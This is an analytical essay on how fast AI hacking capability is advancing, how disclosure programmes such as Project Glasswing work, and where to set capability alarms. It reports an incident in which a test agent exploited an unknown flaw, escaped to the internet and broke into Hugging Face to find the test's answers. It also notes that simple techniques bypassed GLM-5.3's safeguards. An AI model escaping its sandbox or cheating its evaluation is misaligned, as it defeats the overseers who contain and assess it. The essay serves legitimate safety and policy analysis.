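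The catching-up argument explains much of Anthropic's tenfold gain in exploitation. Opus 4.6 was far behind GPT-5.4 on ExploitGym, so part of the gain only brought Anthropic to a level that OpenAI had already passed. The argument explains less of Epoch AI's result, because that index includes models from several companies and Mythos Preview was still months ahead of it. Anthropic also hadn't been behind in every kind of hacking. When AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated network in April, the next best model was Opus 4.6.

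### A trend that was already steepening

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason before answering. The newer estimate implies that tasks get almost six times as long in a year, rather than 2.8 times.

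Before it reported on Mythos Preview, AISI had already concluded that progress was faster than it had thought. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both came out well above even the steeper line. AISI was unsure whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

It is unknown how far above the line they were, because both had completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, and only six of those would take an expert eight hours or more. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks, including few of the longest, and relied on estimates for the rest. The February estimate is fairly robust, since leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

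METR's tests of general software work provide a partly independent check. AISI used them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. Adding one model rarely changes a fitted trend much, so this small difference is weak evidence against a jump. The two sets of tests agree, which is better evidence that the trend was already steep before Mythos Preview.

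### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's 32-step attack takes place on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to take it over. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, and no one responds to the attack. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps. The Decoder reports an average of 16 for Opus 4.6.

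The average number of steps completed rose by six, and complete takeovers went from none to 3 in 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

Mythos still led on at least one other measure. The consultancy Booz Allen ranked 18 models by what they did on a test network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos scored 80, followed by Grok-4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, with 46. But when Booz Allen paired Claude Sonnet 5, which had scored 13, with inexpensive outside software, the pair upset the ranking. Weak models with good tools may be more dangerous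 than a comparison of models alone suggests.

AISI meanwhile spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders had not planted a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. So few runs leave some doubt about reliability, since 12 successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, only that the true success rate is above about 78%.

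*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 42.6 hours and $429 of computing for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had automated security controls but no team watching and responding. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI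 had intended, though no login details, which AISI compares to starting from an existing foothold. The test therefore shows that the models could move through a hardened network unaided, but not whether they could have got in from outside or operated without defenders noticing.

The models also had no internet access, which probably lowered their scores, and AISI regards its results as a minimum estimate of their ability. AISI also says GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions, which would make the difference between the models smaller.

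Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on separate skills. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. The rate for evading detection hardly changed, at 51% and 52%. GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at most of the individual skills, but it never completed Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra completed every time. Small gains in reliability can make that difference in a long attack. However, scores of 100% can also hide a large improvement, so Irregular's figures cannot rule out a real jump between the two models.

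Irregular found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened targets", whereas AISI considers Zero Energy hardened. They may have reached different conclusions because they tested different targets, or because the setup error gave the models a head start. The meaning of "hardened" matters because OpenAI's safety policy uses the term. Under the policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", and rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in November. AISI said its results supported the "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

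### A steep trend with an early arrival

The evidence best supports a steep trend. AISI and METR measured different kinds of work and found similar doubling times, and AISI had revised its estimate before it tested Mythos Preview. Pass-or-fail tests made this growth look more abrupt. The first takeover of The Last Ones followed years of partial progress by weaker models, and something similar may be true of Zero Energy.

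There is fair evidence that Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat the trend in exploiting software flaws, probably by some months of progress. GPT-5.5 soon came close to it on several tests. The evidence of a similar jump in finding flaws is weak.

It is harder to judge whether the trend has become steeper since then. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking, which suggests a one-off gain, but the Astra models suggest continued fast growth. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a 42.4% success rate for that model on ExploitGym, compared with about 17% for Mythos Preview in the original study, though differences in test conditions may account for some of the gap. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a new edition that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The old edition had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, so a perfect score on it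 does not show their remaining limits. According to Thesis9, AISI has raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026 and sees no evidence that the acceleration is slowing.

Harm did not rise in step with ability. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the December results part of "a major step change" in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Yet *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that by September there had been no rise in attacks comparable to the record pace of software patching. In November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes this largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. The attackers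 exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools offered no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. AI mostly made existing methods cheaper and faster, so the rise is poor evidence that criminals had gained the abilities seen in AISI's tests.

Someone who extended Epoch AI's trend line in early 2026 would have expected exploitation skills like Mythos Preview's in about November. They came in April, giving that person about seven months less warning than expected, with an estimated range of three to 13 months.

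## What the comparison with zero-day flaws explains and where it fails

Security engineers already have a routine for dangers that arrive without warning. Someone who finds an unknown flaw in a program privately tells the people who can repair it and waits before publishing the details. Anthropic handled Mythos Preview in much the same way, giving only selected defenders access to the model. Comparing a new capability to a newly found flaw helps explain why the capability is hard to prepare for, but the comparison is misleading about the remedy because a capability can't be patched.

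### The life of a software flaw

A flaw begins as a programmer's mistake and can go unnoticed for decades. *When machines attack*, a BIS paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), mentions one that had reportedly been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years before Mythos Preview found it. An attacker who finds a flaw can exploit it or sell it on the black market. A well-meaning finder reports it to the program's vendor or, if the code is open source, to its maintainers, who are often volunteers. The vendor or maintainers check the report, write a patch that corrects the code, and release it. Each machine remains vulnerable until its owner installs the patch.

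A flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who could fix it don't know about it. If an attacker uses it during that time, those people have had zero days to prepare. Once they know, attackers are racing against everyone who has to write, test or install the patch.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and sets a date for publishing it. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning about the flaw before a patch exists, and the deadline gives the vendor a reason not to delay. Anthropic explains that finders conventionally publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch, since published details help attackers break into machines that don't have it yet.

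Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens these periods starting 1 January 2027. Vendors and maintainers will have 30 days to deal with high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. It will agree on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. The limit remains seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting.

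### Evidence that the window is shrinking

The old deadlines assumed that after one person found a flaw, others would take months to find it. Anthropic no longer believes this, because it sees more people finding the same flaws as models improve. Its public ledger of findings listed two duplicates in early September and about 1,670 on 2 November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so these counts don't reliably show how often flaws are rediscovered. But in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other defenders are finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools may be finding them too.

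It is less clear how much sooner attacks now follow discovery. Crisanto and colleagues write that the interval has shrunk from weeks to minutes, but give no data. They do cite a measurement from the security company CrowdStrike, which covers a later stage of an attack. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to others on the network, 65% faster than the year before. Defenders therefore have less time to contain a break-in, but the figure doesn't measure how long they have to install a patch.

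### From a flaw to a capability

A dangerous AI capability goes through similar stages:

| Stage | Software flaw | Dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A programmer makes a mistake | Training, or a better way of using a model, produces the ability |
| Discovery | A researcher, the vendor or an attacker finds it | Usually the developer finds it, sometimes an outside tester or user |
| Private warning | The finder tells the vendor or maintainers | The developer tells the defenders and governments it chooses |
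| Fix | Someone corrects the code | Developers add safeguards to the model, and defenders repair the flaws it can find |
| Installation | Each owner updates one program | Each organisation updates many programs and strengthens its other defences |

The comparison is most accurate about who has the information. Nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about, and in March 2026 a bank could not have repaired the flaws that only Mythos Preview had found. In both cases the finder decides who gets a warning and when. Everyone else can only build general resilience beforehand, meaning defences that help whatever the flaw turns out to be. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, login checks that require more than a password, and detailed logs for spotting intruders.

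An incident in July 2026 shows why such defences matter. OpenAI was running a hacking test with its models' safeguards off when an agent exploited an unknown flaw in an internal OpenAI service and reached the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test's solutions. OpenAI could not have patched a flaw it didn't know about. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and, as Crisanto and colleagues report, analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days.

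General defences also help against familiar flaws. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker breached nine Mexican government agencies with the help of commercial AI tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to the same BIS paper, standard measures such as patching, changing login details and dividing up the network could have dealt with many of the weaknesses the attacker used.

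### Project Glasswing as coordinated disclosure

Project Glasswing applied coordinated disclosure to an AI capability. Anthropic gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access to Mythos Preview so that they could search for flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic later merged the project with its programme for verified security professionals and created three tiers of access.

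There is an economic case for organising the search for flaws in shared code. A firm bears the cost of finding and reporting a flaw, while everyone who uses the code benefits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that firms may therefore do too little of this work on their own.

The partners searched their own systems, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms try to reproduce the open-source findings and judge their severity before the maintainers receive a report, although some maintainers have asked for unchecked reports. Anthropic also publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it later releases the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint.

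By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web reports that Oracle, which makes business software, switched from quarterly to monthly patches.

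Even without Mythos Preview, business customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of their speed to the fact that they were repairing their own code, so they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers and a disclosure process.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected outsiders to trust claims it would not document. The fingerprints partly address the second objection, but only for individual flaws. Checking a claim about a model's capabilities takes independent testing, such as AISI's. Checking matters more for these claims because a developer that warns about its model's abilities is also advertising the model.

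### Where the comparison fails

Capabilities often follow trends, whereas nobody could have used a trend to predict that OpenBSD contained that particular mistake. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding known flaws, language models went from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). A software company that watched those scores rise could have hired people to handle flaw reports well before April 2026, without knowing which flaws a model would find. Mythos Preview's lead over the trend shortened that warning by some months but did not eliminate it.

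A patch closes one flaw for everyone who installs it, but the model that found the flaw can keep looking for others. A stronger model may also find flaws that an earlier one missed. Repeated searching could still make a program much safer, because it has a finite number of flaws. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement, and Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the rate will stay high or fall as the bugs run out.

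Safeguards that make a model refuse attackers' requests are another partial fix, but they work only while the developer controls the model. In May, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models of this kind. In June, it released one of these models to the public with new safeguards.

A single flaw can affect a huge number of systems too. Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. But one correction to the library's code could fix the flaw for all those devices. A hacking capability, by contrast, threatens unrelated programs whose owners all need skilled people at the same time. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Defenders also have a harder job than attackers because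 they have to protect every system against someone who needs only one way in.

Secrecy also works less well for a capability. A flaw may stay private if its few finders keep quiet, but a developer can't stop its rivals from reaching the same ability. Sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview on several tests. Open-weight models take longer to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent ones performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a gap that had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Counted from April, the newer estimate implied that an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November.

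A model of that kind appeared near the start of that period, when the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the parameters for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. The delay was in effect a very short disclosure window. In May, Anthropic had said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched, and it doesn't include the time needed to install the patches.

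*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the paper's simulated tests. Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, published the analysis. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

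### Fixing is slower than finding

Organisations were slow to install patches even before Mythos Preview. According to Verizon figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite, in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA defines as critical, down from 38% the year before. Exploiting flaws also became the most common way into a victim's systems, accounting for 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen login details.

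The number of published flaws then rose sharply. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about seven newly published critical flaws a day in 2018–21, ten in 2022–25 and almost 20 between 1 April and mid-May 2026. They caution that such counts also depend on how much software exists and how many researchers are looking for flaws. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 93,450 published flaws of all severities in 2026 by 9 November. It could trace only 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, so Glasswing's public findings account for little of the total.

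No one has yet checked most of the candidate flaws Anthropic has found in open-source software. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 of them on 2 November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them without outside review, and had patched 629 of the flaws.

VulnCheck's figures look worse than the dashboard's. In Anthropic's ledger, it found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 reported but not marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the dashboard's total of 629 fixes includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, while VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed". The ledger gained just 15 fixes between early September and early November, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that fixing has stalled. But the ledger is probably out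 of date, because the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period.

On either count, most of the reported flaws had no patch, although many of the reports were recent. In May the dashboard had shown 1,596 reports, and maintainers had patched 97 of those flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The share with a patch rose from about 6% to 12% while the number of reports tripled. These figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft fixed in their own products. They also don't show how many users have installed the patches.

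Mistaken or exaggerated reports add to the maintainers' work. Garrity reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and judged that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real flaws of low severity. Finding flaws faster will only lengthen the queue of reports unless checking and patching speed up too.

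So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks on only 2 of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. This is a reason for less alarm, although the number may be low partly because disclosure let defenders learn of the flaws first.

Blanco also cites Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI and similarly noted that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's parameters, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is weaker evidence than the count of exploited flaws, because attackers rarely reveal which tools they used.

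## Calculating the time left and where to set the alarm

Patching software, making rules and hiring experts all take time. How much time is left depends on how far the technology is from its danger level and how fast its capability is growing. Anyone with a measure of capability and an estimate of its doubling time can make a rough estimate of the time left, then work backwards from the danger level to find the level at which preparation has to start.

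### Warning time

Suppose the length of hacking task that a model can complete doubles every T months. It now stands at C, and serious harm becomes possible at D. The length has to double log<sub>2</sub>(D/C) times to reach the danger level, so the warning time W is:

W = T × log<sub>2</sub>(D/C)

A capability at one eighth of the danger level is three doublings away. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months, which would give 24 months' warning. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months would cut that to about 14 months. If a model arrives 7 months ahead of the trend, as Mythos Preview did by Epoch AI's central estimate, about 7 months remain.

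These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the danger level for AI hacking, and AISI says its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Still, the revised doubling time would have shortened a planner's initial estimate of two years by ten months, and the jump would have shortened it by another seven, with no change in the danger level.

If the true danger level is twice as high as the planner assumed, the warning time grows by only one doubling time, less than five months at the faster rate. Two experts who disagree by a factor of two about what counts as dangerous may therefore still agree on when to start. A mistake about the doubling time is more serious when the danger is several doublings away, because it changes the length of every doubling.

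### How reliable the inputs are

METR publishes a widely used series of this kind for software work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 from 2023 and 89 from 2024. Three doublings would take about 19, 13 or 9 months, so the choice of starting year alone can halve the answer. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. After METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

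The present level of capability is harder to estimate than the trend. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, or between five and six months of progress at a 4.7-month doubling time. That error cancels out if the danger level comes from the same tasks and the same people, since the formula uses only the ratio of the two levels, but not if the danger level comes from real attacks and the present level from a test.

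Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI performs much worse on real work than on tests. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold overestimate would put the present level five doublings too high, equivalent to about two years of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. The gap may be smaller for hacking, because an attacking model usually gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked, whereas a researcher may wait weeks to learn whether an idea was good.

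The same proportional increase in task length can also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A capability still in the 2-to-30-minute range could pass through it much sooner than the formula predicts.

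The assumption most likely to fail is that the doubling time stays constant. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. By November, the forecast looked more accurate than she had thought. In METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours, though on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, three doublings take just under 11 months.

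AI may also be shortening its own doubling time by helping with AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic in October. According to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. If hacking capabilities also advanced twice as fast, a 14-month warning would shrink to seven months.

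### Response time and Mosca's inequality

A 14-month warning is long enough for some responses and far too short for others. Anthropic reported in May that a patch took two weeks on average, so a single patch fits easily into even a 7-month warning. A contested rule may take more than 24 months, since the US standard for the finest airborne particles spent five years in court. Governments also need years to recruit scarce experts, according to Winter and Bullock. These steps often have to happen in sequence. If a government must hire specialists before it can draft a rule, and then give firms a year to comply, it has to add the three periods together.

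Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published in late 2024, urged governments to act on AI within eighteen months. It also repeated a warning from about a year earlier that leading models might pose real risks in hacking and weapons within two to three years. The eighteen months ended in the spring of 2026, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The estimate was good, though Anthropic had some control over the date.

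The cryptographer Michele Mosca gave the comparison a more general form, originally for quantum computers. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years it will take to move to new encryption, and z the years until a quantum computer can break the old kind. There is a problem if:

x + y > z

The secrecy period matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose the data must stay secret for ten years, the move to new encryption takes eight, and the quantum computer arrives in fifteen. The last messages under the old encryption go out in year 8 and should stay secret until year 18, but the attacker can read them from year 15. To protect everything, the organisation would have to finish the move by year 5, ten years before the computer arrives.

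With hacking, x is often zero. A bank that repairs a flaw before anyone can exploit it has lost nothing, so it only has to compare response time with warning time. But x is above zero for products that nobody can update. If a manufacturer sells cameras that cannot be patched and stay in use for ten years, the last insecure camera leaves the factory when the response is complete and remains exposed for another ten years.

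### The open-weight lag

If the developer restricts access to a model that reaches the danger level, defenders still have until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, on which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6. The seven-month figure comes from complete attacks on simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks, although complete attacks are closer to what defenders fear.

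In the example with 7 months' warning, defenders have 11 to 14 months before the capability is freely available, because the lag adds 4 to 7 months. Someone who first hears of the danger from the developer's announcement has only the lag. That is enough time to patch known flaws and tighten login checks, but probably not to recruit a team or pass a law.

Even that much extra time will be cut short if thieves copy the parameters, or if the developer sells access with safeguards that attackers can get round. The lag also varies, and AISI says its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models can reproduce the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, did not reproduce it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with AISI's American counterpart, found the model significantly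 worse at hacking than the newest leading models. A month later, just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it. Defenders have only until the fastest follower catches up, so it is safer to plan with the short end of the range.

When an open-weight model catches up, the price usually drops too. A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

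### Where to put the alarm

An alarm level has to be low enough that the technology cannot reach the danger level before the response is ready. Let R be the response time and I the interval between tests. The interval counts because a model may pass the alarm level the day after a test, so that nobody notices until the next one. Let J be the largest jump ahead of trend that the planner wants to be able to absorb, in months of normal progress. Turning the warning-time formula around gives the alarm level A:

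A = D × 2<sup>−(R + I + J)/T</sup>

If tests run every three months and a response takes nine, the planner has to cover 12 months, or 19 if a seven-month jump is possible. The last column of the table assumes that the danger level is a 20-hour task, the time AISI thinks a human expert would need to take over The Last Ones.

| Doubling time | Jump to absorb | Alarm level as a share of the danger level | Alarm level if danger begins at 20-hour tasks |
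|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | none | 35% | 7.1 hours |
| 4.7 months | none | 17% | 3.4 hours |
| 8 months | 7 months | 19% | 3.9 hours |
| 4.7 months | 7 months | 6% | 1.2 hours |

These figures are also illustrations. Testing more often or responding faster lets the planner set the alarm higher. At the 4.7-month doubling time with no jump, monthly tests would raise it from 17% to 23%, while cutting the response from nine months to four would instead raise it to 36%.

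The lower the alarm is set, the more often it will go off for a danger that never comes. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that progress has a 10% chance of stalling for good during each doubling. An alarm at 35% of the danger level would then be false about 15% of the time, one at 17% about 24% of the time, and one at 6% about 35% of the time. Even when the danger does come, a low alarm can go off much earlier than needed. If the planner sets it at 6% and the doubling time turns out to be 8 months with no jump, the technology passes the alarm level 32 months before the danger level, when 12 would have been enough. The planner also cannot guard against every jump. Allowing for one as large as Epoch AI's upper estimate for Mythos Preview, 13 months ahead of trend, would mean setting the alarm at 2.5%, or tasks of half an hour.

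### What real alarms measure

These calculations require a danger level, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a way to choose one. It starts with a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For AI, the threshold might limit how much a model raises the probability that criminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. Analysts would then trace how capabilities could lead to harm and look for the capability level at which the risk exceeds the limit.

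Koessler and colleagues nonetheless advise companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates. They recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and they consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

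Lawmakers have mostly based thresholds on computation instead. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk and places stricter duties on their developers. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training begins, so a compute threshold can provide earlier warning than any test of the finished model.

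Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would require tests only for models above the threshold, restrict only those that proved dangerous, and raise the threshold if a generation of models turned out harmless. Without this filter, every start-up would have to pay for expensive tests. The article concedes that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get less of their ability from training computation, so a dangerous one might fall below the threshold. Better algorithms have the same effect over time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) concludes that computation should set a minimum level of caution, never a maximum.

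AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, often in the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI policy, promoted the term in 2024 for promises that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer will have specified safeguards in place, and will delay the model if they are not ready. Anthropic has had a policy with this structure since September 2023. Even a company that doubts the danger can easily make such a promise, because it requires almost nothing until the capability appears. But if the trigger is the dangerous capability itself and the safeguards take nine months to build, the developer will face nine months of either delay or exposure to the danger.

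Google has tried to avoid that problem by setting an alert below its critical level. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed the alert level for hacking in early 2025. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months, and sped up its work on safeguards. The alert worked for Google, but a bank or ministry that needs nine months to prepare could not have relied on it. Newman and colleagues call for wider safety margins, and they object that Google alone decided where to set the threshold, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

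### How alarms fail

An alarm is useless if the test behind it can no longer distinguish between models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of AISI's hacking tasks. METR said in January that it had relatively few tasks left that the newest models could not do, and it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. Cotra notes that the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 hours to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range represents nearly 16 months of progress, which is more than the margin in most of the worked examples.

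METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results suggest that some abilities are still well short of human level. But a computer cannot check the answers to tasks like these, so measuring performance on them takes skilled people and more time.

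Building a harder test also takes months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and with a doubling time of 4.7 months, capability more than doubles in that period. Testers therefore need to start on the next test while models still score well below the maximum on the current one.

An alarm can come late if testers fail to get the best out of a model (poor elicitation), even when models are still far from the test's maximum score. When AISI tried a larger token budget, leading models could complete tasks about seven times as long, which is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the faster rate. If a regulator watched the low-budget score while attackers paid for the larger budget, the entire 12-month margin behind the 17% alarm would be gone. AISI has a good reason to keep the low limit in its trend, because without it the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.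 But a score that works for following a trend can still be a poor basis for an alarm, and it would be safer to use the best result that testers can get by any method.

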